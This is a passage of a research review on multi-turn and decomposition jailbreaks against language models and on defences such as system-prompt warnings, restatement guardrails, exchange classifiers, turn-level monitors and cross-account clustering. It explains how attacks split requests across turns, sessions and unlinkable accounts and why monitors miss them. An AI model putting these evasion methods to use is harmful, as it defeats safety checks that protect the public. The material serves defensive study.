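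However, the two sets of attacks were produced differently. Song and colleagues trained models to write the multi-turn attacks, tested the attacks on several target models, and kept those that worked. They rewrote and retested borderline attacks, and used the successes to train the next version of the generator. The single-turn attacks came from a different generator and were not selected this way. The multi-turn side had therefore already had many tries before the comparison began.

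The 44.8-point gain also comes from the five categories in which single-turn attacks had done worst. Some of those low rates were probably due partly to chance and would have risen in any second test. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. On a small DeepSeek model, the multi-turn attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time when judged by Llama Guard and 26.6% when judged by GPT-4o mini, a larger gap than any reported gain from extra turns.

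Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a small model to talk an AI agent into misusing its tools, for example by sending out private data. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, so the main result didn't depend on a judge's opinion. In one training run the attacker could send up to three messages, and in another it could send only one, with a larger limit on length. The highest success rates were 77.4% with up to three messages and 73.1% with one.

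The number of tries was unequal here too, but this time the multi-turn side had more, so its four-point lead is less impressive. The longer limit for single messages probably had little effect, because the attacker settled on prompts of about 70 tokens. Both versions learned to send one short, blunt instruction and used little persuasion.

These are peak rates during training, which chance can inflate, and the paper compares only one run of each kind. The attacker had also done most of its adapting during training, so it may have had little left to learn from the replies in any one conversation. The target was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. When Nellessen and Kachman tried the single-message attacker on other models, it succeeded 56.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but almost never on GPT-5 Nano or Claude 3 Haiku. They didn't test whether extra turns would help against those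 more resistant models.

An average can also hide a large effect confined to one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) reports attempts to get an AI agent to make payments it shouldn't. Across seven categories of attack, 10 of about 38,200 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,400 multi-turn attempts. The success rate was nearly fourteen times higher with several turns, but almost all of the increase came from one category, in which attackers used forged receipts. In that category, 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other six categories combined, 9 single-turn attempts and 18 multi-turn attempts succeeded, out of roughly 35,000 of each.

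Even the forged-receipt attacks came from a single cluster of sessions. They show that using several turns can matter a great deal for a particular trick, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed the earliest messages from finished multi-turn attacks and checked whether the rest still worked.

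Suppose an attack has $j$ messages and a judge gives its last reply the score $v$. The researchers send only the last $k$ messages, unchanged and in the same order, in a new conversation. The target model writes new replies, and the last of these gets the score $\tilde{v}_k$. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of messages that does about as well as the original:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\}$$

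Here $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score that the researchers allow. Dividing $H_{\text{eff}}$ by $j$ gives the share of the messages that the attack still needs.

In one five-turn attack, the successive replies scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, with 5 meaning success. In a new conversation, the last message alone scored only 4, but the last two messages together scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore 2 of the 5 turns, a share of 0.4.

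Wei and colleagues applied this test to successful attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B and by TROJail, a trained attacker model, on Llama 3.1 8B. For two-turn attacks, the average share of turns needed was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. Each two-turn attack has a share of either 0.5 or 1, so more than half of them worked with the last message alone. For longer attacks, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6.

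The first experiment included few successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, so the researchers ran a larger one with 1,500 harmful requests. It produced 111 such attacks, with an average share of 0.51, or about two and a half of the five messages. The researchers could also often reproduce a failed attack's highest score without its earliest messages.

These results suggest that much of the history in a long attack isn't needed to get the final answer. But the five-turn attacks still needed two or three messages on average, so the results don't suggest that one is usually enough.

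They also don't show that the early turns were useless to the attacker. Suppose our customer first asks about the history of barbecue, and the chatbot mentions that the owner's grandmother brought a particular pepper from Trinidad. The customer then asks two questions about the pepper and learns what is in the sauce. Those two questions might get the same answer in a new chat, but the customer wouldn't have known to ask them without the first reply.

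Wei and colleagues make the same distinction between recovering an attack and discovering it. Their test begins after the attacker has written the later messages, so those messages already reflect whatever the attacker learned from the early replies. To measure the value of the early turns, a different experiment would have an attacker write the later messages without having had the earlier conversation.

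The estimates are somewhat uncertain. A model's replies vary, so a short replay may succeed or fail by luck, and the researchers say that repeating the replays would make the results more robust. The horizon also depends on the judge and on the size of $\epsilon$. If no replay reaches the original score, not even one with all the messages, the attack has no effective horizon and can't be included in the average.

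The finding probably doesn't apply to fragmentation. X-Teaming and TROJail produce whole requests that can make sense without the earlier messages, but each message in Jigsaw Puzzles supplies either the rules for joining the fragments or a piece of the question. If the attacker left out the first half of those messages, the chatbot would have neither the rules nor the complete question. On a model like Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker could put all the fragments into one message but could not leave many of them out.

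## Safeguards that read the whole conversation

When the sauce shop's customer sends half a word at a time, a safeguard needs the earlier messages to find the question. But the chatbot has those messages too and may still answer, so the safeguard must also recognise the request that the pieces form together. If it blocks too much, it will also block questions from customers with allergies.

### Warnings in the system prompt

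The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. It needs no second model, and it applies to every turn because the chatbot receives it along with the whole conversation.

On GPT-4, Yang and colleagues' warning about persuasion lowered Jigsaw Puzzles' success rate from 92% to 84%, and their warning about split questions lowered it to 76%. The attack counted as successful if even one of 15 attempts worked, so the warnings may have stopped many more attempts than you would expect from these rates. The researchers give no figures for harmless questions, so it is unknown how often the warnings led GPT-4 to refuse them wrongly.

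More detailed instructions don't seem to help much more. *StructBreak* (2026) tested an attack that hides requests in complicated images. Telling models to inspect the image for hidden intent and check that the request was safe before answering lowered the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points on average, but the attack still worked for 19 of 20 requests on some models.

A warning also relies on the model under attack to refuse. The warning fails if that model doesn't recognise the assembled question, or recognises it and answers anyway, as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes did.

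### Restating the request

Broomfield and colleagues built a three-step guardrail based on structural safety generalisation, their idea that a model should respond equally safely to every form of the same request.

1. A model restates the whole input, including any images, as one instruction in plain English, without answering it.
2. The chatbot receives only the restatement, and a judge checks whether it refuses.
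3. If it refuses, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the original input.

If a customer scattered the sauce question through a message, the restatement would be something like "Tell me the house sauce recipe", which the chatbot already refuses. The restatement should also leave out any rules the customer added about how to answer, since those rules accounted for nearly all of Jigsaw Puzzles' success on GPT-4. When Sun and colleagues had models write out a hidden request and then answer it in the same reply, most of the models still answered. Here, the chatbot instead uses a fresh prompt to decide whether to answer.

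Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with two attacks that split a request across several images. The guardrail lowered the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, but the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the system refused, rose from 13% to 17%. Nvidia's widely used NeMo Guardrails lowered the attack success rate to 7%, but its false positive rate was 42%.

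The test included only 90 harmless instructions, so the four-point rise could be due to chance. Those instructions also came in the same odd image formats as the attacks, so a guardrail would probably refuse fewer ordinary questions. The main drawback may be the extra computation, since every permitted request takes three model calls instead of one.

If the guardrail's first model misreads the fragments, the chatbot may accept the inaccurate restatement and then answer the original request. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a restating model at least as capable as the chatbot. For Jigsaw Puzzles, that model would also need to see the earlier turns. Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail only on image attacks, so it is uncertain how well it would work on text fragments.

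The defence in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) transcribes any text in an image and adds it to the rest of the prompt before a guardrail checks the result. This stopped split requests from getting past a guardrail that could read only text, but made no significant difference to one that could already read images. These results suggest that this kind of safeguard helps by supplying the part of the request that the guardrail was missing, rather than by making it better at recognising harmful requests.

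*SAID* (2025) describes a variation that lists the main aims of a prompt, tests whether the model refuses each one, and rejects the whole prompt if the model refuses any of them. That could suit a message that mixes one forbidden question with several harmless ones. Neither method would do much against decomposition, because the celery question would still look harmless when restated plainly.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

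Anthropic released its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The company wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its models may and may not help with, and used it to generate training examples for an input filter and an output filter. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

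Further testing found two ways around them. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker spreads harmful information across segments of a harmless text and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by using innocent names for sensitive things.

The two methods work well together against filters that check the input and output separately. Suppose a customer hides the sauce question in a long stock list and has the chatbot call each ingredient a flower. The input filter receives what looks like a stock list, and the output filter receives what looks like gardening advice. Both may miss the recipe even if each classifies its own text reasonably.

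An exchange classifier closes this gap by checking the reply together with the prompt. It first assesses the prompt alone, then reassesses the exchange every few words as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the reply had begun, because the model put the fragments together in ways that resembled ciphers the classifier could already detect. They gave the reply to their existing type of input classifier instead of training a new one.

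The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two filters, mainly because a larger model had to read every reply. The researchers reduced this compute in two stages.

They first built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier can be set to flag exchanges on weak evidence, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

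They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the protected model produces anyway as it writes. At token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is a long list of numbers describing the model's internal state, $W$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens before converting them, so one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

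The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores for the final decision. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe also runs throughout the reply, which should help with requests like those in CodeAttack, where the harm signal appeared only after the model had started to answer.

Anthropic invited outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight and graders scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

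| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused one request in 2,000, or 0.05%. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. The drop from the separate filters in the table is just under a third.

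The final system's cost savings are much clearer than its security gains. If it had been no better than the separate filters, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The results are also harder to compare because the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models.

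In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak (one that worked on all eight questions) for the final system. Testers in the programme found none for the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The automated search by Davies and colleagues also beat the classifiers, possibly an earlier version, that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Paid testers working by hand may therefore miss attacks that a large search would find.

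Even a successful attack may produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, using two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that lowers the score less. Zhu and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that newer models also lose less performance, though most of the jailbreaks they tested were of other kinds.

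A company can make its classifiers stricter by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, which blocks a wider range of harmless and borderline requests than earlier models did. According to the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic still said in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. It described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially "narrow".

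An exchange classifier has less evidence of harm when an attacker uses decomposition, splitting a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Catching this attack requires a safeguard that considers what information all the answers provide together.

### When more history makes detection worse

Giving an existing guardrail the whole conversation can make it miss more attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 on six sets of conversations. The guardrail judged the chat model's replies and was set to block 5% of harmless conversations. On five of the six sets, it missed more attacks with the history than without it. On conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it missed 60.6% of attacks with the history and 22.6% without it.

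A September 2026 study, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found a similar problem with a detector that uses gradients. The detector, GradSafe, pairs a prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce changes in a similar direction, so the detector compares each new prompt with a stored example of that direction:

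$$S(x) = \cos(g_x, g_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $g_x$ is the gradient for the new prompt and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average for known harmful prompts. The calculation requires the model's weights, so only someone who has them can use this defence.

GradSafe's designers intended it for single prompts. The researchers applied it to groups of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 537 human-written jailbreak conversations. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

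With three turns at a time, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from an AI model, but fell to 0.76 when they came from real users. The threshold that had worked well on the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones. Length may explain part of the difference, because most of the artificial conversations had only two turns. The real conversations also included some jailbreak attempts, which the researchers left in as a normal part of real traffic.

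Against real conversations, using more history gave worse results.

| Attacks and model | One turn | Three turns | All turns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The researchers think that harmless messages dilute the signal from harmful ones. This explanation fits the results for Llama but not for Qwen, where using all the turns worked slightly better. Even the best setting on Llama caught only about half of the human-written attacks when it was allowed to flag 10% of harmless conversations.

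The detector rated the 149 successful Crescendo attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats. The attack messages tended to be polite and formal, and the harmful material appeared in the model's replies, which the detector didn't receive. The study also included no attack like Jigsaw Puzzles, where checking one turn at a time would presumably work poorly because each turn contains only a fragment of the question.

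Some methods do more than join all the messages together. In *TRACE* (2026), a model picks out cues from the conversation, weighs two hypotheses about the user's intent, and decides how to respond. Of the defences compared, this had the lowest attack success rate on six of seven multi-turn attacks, and it did not make the model noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests.

### Deciding when to stop a conversation

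A safeguard that scores a conversation as it goes along also needs a threshold for stopping it. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing one from a set of known attacks. If the set contains $n$ attacks and the owner wants to stop a share $\gamma$ of new ones, they pick the least strict threshold that stops at least this share of the set in time:

$$\frac{n+1}{n}\,\gamma$$

Suppose the sauce shop has 60 recorded attacks and wants to stop 90% of new ones before the chatbot reveals anything. The formula gives 91.5%, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of the 60. That threshold will stop at least 90% of new attacks on average, provided they come from the same mix as the recorded ones.

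New kinds of attack violate that condition. When the researchers tested strategies missing from the recorded set, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a chatbot that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

The quality of the score therefore matters a great deal. When they blocked 5% of harmless conversations, the researchers' best versions missed 3.4% to 12.5% of automated attacks. On two sets with human-written attacks and real users' harmless conversations, they missed 19.8% and 47.2% of attacks. The 47.2% figure came from a model that the researchers had set up to comply more readily.

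In their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues recommend measuring how early a monitor intervenes as well as how often it is right. *THRD* (2026) evaluates each reply after sending it and uses the result at the next turn, which may be soon enough for an attack that builds up gradually. In Jigsaw Puzzles, however, the last reply contains the whole answer, so THRD would have to catch the attack through its separate check of the conversation history.

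Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that checks each reply before the user gets it. At turn $t$ it receives

$$x_t = (H_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde{r}_t)$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $q_t$ is the new message, and $\tilde{r}_t$ is the reply that the chatbot proposes to send. The right moment to intervene is the first turn at which the information becomes sufficient for the harmful goal $g$:

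$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

If the chatbot has already told the customer that the sauce contains anchovies and malt vinegar, and its next reply would give the quantities, $t^*$ is the turn of that reply. If the reply would say only "a little of each", the customer might still not know enough to make the sauce. The same questions can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on the answers.

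Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker collect information from a chatbot until an evaluator judged it sufficient. The turn at which this happened was $t^*$ for that conversation. They trained a small Qwen model on these conversations, which were about chemistry and cybersecurity, to block at $t^*$ and not before. They also trained it on harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary.

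They compared TurnGate with several other monitors, including the Sequential Monitor, an earlier design that accumulates the user's messages but ignores the replies.

| Monitor | Text it receives | Harmless conversations allowed | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Messages and replies | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | Messages and replies | 82.6% | 78.7% |
| Sequential Monitor (GPT-5.2) | Messages only | 64.8% | 41.2% |
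| TurnGate | Messages and replies | 83.4% | 17.7% |

TurnGate missed far fewer attacks than the others, but it blocked about one in six harmless conversations. Those conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate for ordinary users would probably be lower. TurnGate also stopped 40.9% of the attacks earlier than necessary. Stopping an attack early does no harm, but it shows how hard it is to find the right turn to step in.

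Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the replies. That makes sense in principle, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks with the replies than the Sequential Monitor did without them, although GPT-5.2 also blocked fewer harmless conversations. Training clearly made a large difference, since a version of the same Qwen model with simpler training on the same kind of data missed 73.8% of attacks. Retraining TurnGate without the replies would show how much they contribute.

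TurnGate's training carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity.

It was also much weaker against an attacker who could keep trying. In a live test, the attacker backed up after each blocked or unhelpful reply and tried another approach. With one round of up to five attempts, 26% of attacks succeeded. With five rounds, just under 68% did, compared with about 77% for the next best monitor the researchers highlight. A company could suspend users whose messages keep setting off the monitor, but an attacker with several unlinked accounts could continue from another.

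## Safeguards that must link separate sessions and accounts

A monitor such as TurnGate reads one conversation at a time, so it can't connect the copycat's questions about fish, barley and salt if each comes in a new chat.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this separation helps an attacker. They gave nine models the steps of two harmful tasks, building a phishing kit and making a firebomb. They counted an attempt as successful if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the steps came in one prompt, 26.0% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% in separate sessions. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, did not become meaningfully more vulnerable.

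To catch an attacker who splits a request across sessions or accounts, the provider has to store earlier requests, work out which ones belong together, and judge what the combined answers would reveal, all before it sends the next answer. Linking the requests is the hard part, and the main clues are who sent them and what they are about.

### One account, many sessions

Linking sessions is easiest when the attacker always uses the same account. In a 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. The monitor raised more false alarms when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

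Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, instead keeps a list of what each user has obtained. Experts first break each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires. After session $j$, a model reads the assistant's output and records which capabilities it supplied as a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$. The user's total is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

where $\lor$ means that a capability counts once any session has supplied it. If the shop's list were "salty ingredient, sour ingredient, quantities", one session might give (1,0,0) and another (0,1,0), for a total of (1,1,0). Chats about parking would add nothing. Magnet flags the user once the total includes enough of the list.

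The researchers compared three detectors on 336 scenarios.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

Most of the improvement came simply from combining sessions. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's lead over the middle method is about five attacks, which could be due to chance. Magnet also can't detect an attack that the experts left off the list.

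Both monitors assume that one account belongs to one person, but several people can share an account. A catering firm whose staff use the same login might appear to be collecting the recipe even though each employee asked about a different customer's diet.

### Clustering across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a four-step monitor that looks for related activity across all accounts.

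1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a list of numbers, $e_t$, that represents its meaning.
3. The system finds the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
4. If the request is suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the related transcripts together and decides whether to refuse.

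The third step compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each cluster and picks

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$$

Comparing requests with cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing them with every earlier transcript. The language model also processes only a small share of traffic, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

In the test, one model planned cyberattacks and gave the pieces to GPT-5.2 workers in separate contexts. The researchers hid these attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

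| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped at both levels, though Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. As in FragBench, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. A rate of 1.47% means wrongly refusing about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, more than the 272 harmful conversations mixed in with them.

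Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its workings. They found that it sometimes put related requests in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and kept ambiguous examples in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt. The researchers say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

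Clustering works when the pieces of an attack have something recognisable in common. The copycat's three questions are all about the house sauce, but customers with allergies ask about the sauce too, so clustering could group their questions with the copycat's.

### Matching requests by purpose

Standard embedding models group texts by topic, so they may fail to link two questions that serve the same goal but look unrelated. Liao and colleagues trained a small model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to place such questions close together. For each new question, the system retrieves the closest earlier ones and gives them all to a guardrail.

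In a test with reworded questions, the ten closest matches included an average of 64.9% of the other pieces of the same task, compared with 58.8% for the best standard model, which was more than 25 times larger. With Llama 3.1 8B as the guardrail, the system flagged 49.5% of the questions from harmful tasks when it retrieved one question and 76.5% when it retrieved five. With five, 91.2% of its flags were correct. However, the store in that test held only pieces of split-up tasks, so the guardrail would probably make more mistakes in ordinary traffic.

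The researchers tested retrieval separately with 50,000 real user queries in the store. The closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time, but only 77.2% after they added similar-looking questions from other tasks. When a match is wrong, the guardrail judges a user partly on someone else's question. Liao and colleagues warn that this could make innocent users appear harmful, and they describe the method as a way to select cases for review rather than a complete defence.

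Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, designed a system that uses no account information at all. One model represents a request's surface meaning, and another represents its likely purpose. If the request nearly repeats an earlier one, it gets the same decision. Otherwise, the system compares its purpose vector $z_t$ with the vector $z_j$ of every stored request, and blocks it if

$$\max_j\,(z_t \cdot z_j) > \tau$$

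where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen in advance. One close match is enough, whoever sent the earlier request.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77% of harmful tasks, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. In a live test, TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. The rate rose only to 18% when the attacker could optimise against TwinGate's weights.

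These results are good, but Sun and colleagues took their harmless requests from general-purpose datasets and did not match them to the pieces of the harmful tasks. The false-alarm rate could be much higher for people who have ordinary reasons to ask the same questions as an attacker.

Storage is another constraint. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory could hold about six million requests, so at the tested rate of 1,000 requests per second it would fill up in 100 minutes. Merging similar entries let the system keep most of its accuracy with a quarter of the storage. A larger database could keep everyone's requests for longer, but that also increases the privacy risk.

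### Two worlds with the same requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, identifies a problem that better matching can't solve. A service that can link some accounts but not all of them can't tell who will combine the answers, even though it has the full history and the time and account of every request.

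Suppose the sauce shop receives three questions from three accounts:

- Does the house sauce contain fish?
- Can someone with coeliac disease eat it?
- How much salt is in a serving?

Suppose two sets of questions have identical wording, times, accounts and histories. In the first case, the copycat controls all three accounts and puts the answers together at home. In the second, the questions come from three strangers, one with a fish allergy, one with coeliac disease and one with high blood pressure.

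A safeguard that has only this information must act the same way in both worlds. If it refuses the salt question, it stops the copycat in one world and turns away the person with high blood pressure in the other. If it answers all three questions, the copycat gets the recipe in one world and nobody gets it in the other. If it decides partly at random, its chance of refusing is the same in both worlds.

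Further analysis of the requests doesn't help. An embedding, a suspicion score or the chatbot's draft reply would also be the same in both worlds, because the system would calculate it from the same information.

The safeguard can still stop the copycat by refusing some honest customers as well. Sun and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate that any safeguard could achieve if attackers get one attempt per question and their requests look just like everyone else's:

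$$\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

$B$ is the average number of honest requests that the safeguard refuses. $D$ is a sum over all the tasks the owner wants to prevent, where each task adds the number of honest people who ask the necessary question that the fewest of them ask.

Suppose that for every copycat, ten honest customers ask about fish, six about coeliac disease and four about salt. Refusing the salt question stops every copycat and turns away the fewest honest customers, four per copycat, so $D$ is 4. If the owner is willing to refuse only 1% of the 20 honest questions, $B$ is 0.2, and the copycat still succeeds 95% of the time.

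### Why the grouping of ordinary users matters

The trade-off is much better if honest users are recognisable. For example, most of the salt questions might come from a dietitian who asks on behalf of many clients and always uses the same account. The shop could then learn to answer the dietitian and refuse the question from unfamiliar accounts. This would stop a copycat with a new account, and the dietitian would be refused perhaps once.

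If every person with high blood pressure asks once from a new account, the same rule turns them all away. The questions are the same in both cases, but in the first case the accounts' history helps separate honest users from the copycat.

In Sun and colleagues' data, safeguards could refuse far fewer honest requests when those requests came from stable, recognisable groups. With perfect knowledge of what each request supplied, stopping all single-attempt attacks meant refusing about 0.8% of matching honest requests from such groups, but 17.5% when each honest user appeared only once. The researchers also repeatedly assigned honest requests to groups at random and applied a simple rule based on new groups. With refusals limited to 1%, the median attack success rate was 80%.

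### What retries change

Retries undermine even the favourable case. To keep the copycat out, the safeguard must refuse the salt question every time they ask it. An honest customer who asks again gets the same repeated refusals, which use up the owner's limit faster. With up to $R$ attempts per question, the lowest achievable attack success rate becomes

$$\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right\}$$

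where $\beta$ is the share of honest requests that the owner is willing to refuse, and $d$ is the share the safeguard would have to refuse to stop every attack if each user had one attempt. In the example with 20 honest questions, $d$ is 0.2, and a second attempt raises the copycat's success rate from 95% to 97.5%. In the researchers' most favourable grouping, a 1% limit was enough to stop every attack with one attempt. With two attempts 37% succeeded, and with sixteen 92% did.

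This result depends on counting every refusal as a separate loss. If the owner counts only the customers who never get an answer, retries don't change the calculation.

Retries raise the attacker's chance of success. If the copycat has a 50% chance of getting each of the three answers on any attempt, and attempts are independent, they get all three 12.5% of the time with one attempt per question and 82% of the time with four. Retries also give the copycat information about which approaches work, which can improve those odds further. In the researchers' simulations, attackers who learned from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who stuck to one approach. Refusals don't provide comparable information for improving the safeguard, because they don't reveal whether the person was a copycat or a customer.

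### Testing ten policies

Sun and colleagues tested the theory with 91 programming tasks that involved unauthorised activity. Commercial models refused each task when asked directly, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone. Together the tasks required 365 separate pieces of code, for which the researchers collected 11,393 benign requests that produced code passing the same tests.

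The researchers allowed each policy to deny at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The ten policies included one with no defence and one with exact information about which piece of code each request supplied. The researchers trained and adjusted the defences on some of the 91 tasks, then evaluated them on 21 others and on 23 tasks from families that were new to the defences. The table shows the results with one attempt.

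| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests denied | Attack success, new families | Matched requests denied, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
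| Judge with list of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with record of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of the pieces | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy stayed within the limit for unrelated requests. Among those that also met the 1% limit, the best still let through 97.6% of attacks on the main tasks and 99.0% on the new families. In an easier version of the test, matching requests to known pieces stopped every attack on the first attempt, but one retry raised the attacks' average success rate to 98.9%.

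The results for the practical defences are not very strong evidence against the original systems. The adapted versions of TwinGate and clustering had thresholds that blocked nothing, because no useful setting met both limits during calibration. The language-model judges all used the same small model and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests opened with a background passage longer than that, so the judges rarely received the actual question.

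The policy with exact knowledge made no mistakes about what a request supplied, yet it still had to deny more than a fifth of the matched requests to stop every attack. When it kept a separate record for each account, it denied no honest requests but stopped none of the attacks that used new accounts.

The researchers chose at random which of several matching requests belonged to the attacker, so nothing in a request could reveal who sent it. Real attackers may leave clues, as the attackers in Brown and colleagues' tests did. The experiment therefore can't show how often a provider would face the worst case.

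The 1% limit is also strict if few people ask sensitive questions. If matched requests make up 0.1% of all traffic, denying 22.3% of them would affect only about 0.02% of all requests, which a provider might accept. But the refusals would fall mainly on people with legitimate work in the area, such as security engineers.

### Identity, cost and permission

The theory assumes that attackers can get accounts the service can't link, retry easily, and use the answers however they like. A provider can try to change any of these conditions.

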